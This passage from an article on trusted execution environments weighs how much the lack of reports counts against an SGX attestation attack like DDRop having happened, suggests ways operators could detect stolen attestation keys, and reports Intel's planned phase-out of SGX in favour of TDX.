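The lack of reports is weaker evidence against such an attack having happened if victims would rarely notice one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack was put at 20% before considering the lack of reports. If victims would notice and report nine out of ten attacks, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 2%. If they would notice and report only one in ten, it should fall only to about 18%. The second case seems closer to the truth for an attack like DDRop, in which the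 victim keeps running with valid attestation.

The absence of reported attacks would be better evidence that none had occurred if operators looked for signs of them. Installing an interposer means opening the server and usually switching it off, so unexplained downtime is worth comparing with maintenance records and camera footage. A service that logs every attestation could also check whether one server's certificate appears in two places at once, which would suggest a stolen key. Public lists of machines would make this easier. A thief who used the key rarely, against a single customer, might still go unnoticed.

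### The end of SGX

In October 2026 Intel announced that its coming Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to support SGX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will maintain existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and concentrate on TDX. Intel says customers prefer to protect a whole virtual machine, which needs few changes to their software, whereas SGX requires developers to adapt each program. It didn't give security as a reason.

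The change won't remove the weakness behind TEE.fail and DDRop, because TDX uses the same kind of memory encryption. On current processors, TDX relies on an SGX enclave to certify its signing keys, so Intel will have to move that job to another part of the chip. Intel plans better attestation for TDX, post-quantum cryptography, and TDX Connect, which supports direct, protected transfers between a virtual machine and a device such as a GPU. It hasn't given dates for any of them. Blockchain networks such as Secret, which keep their master keys in SGX enclaves, have until the early 2030s to move to something else.
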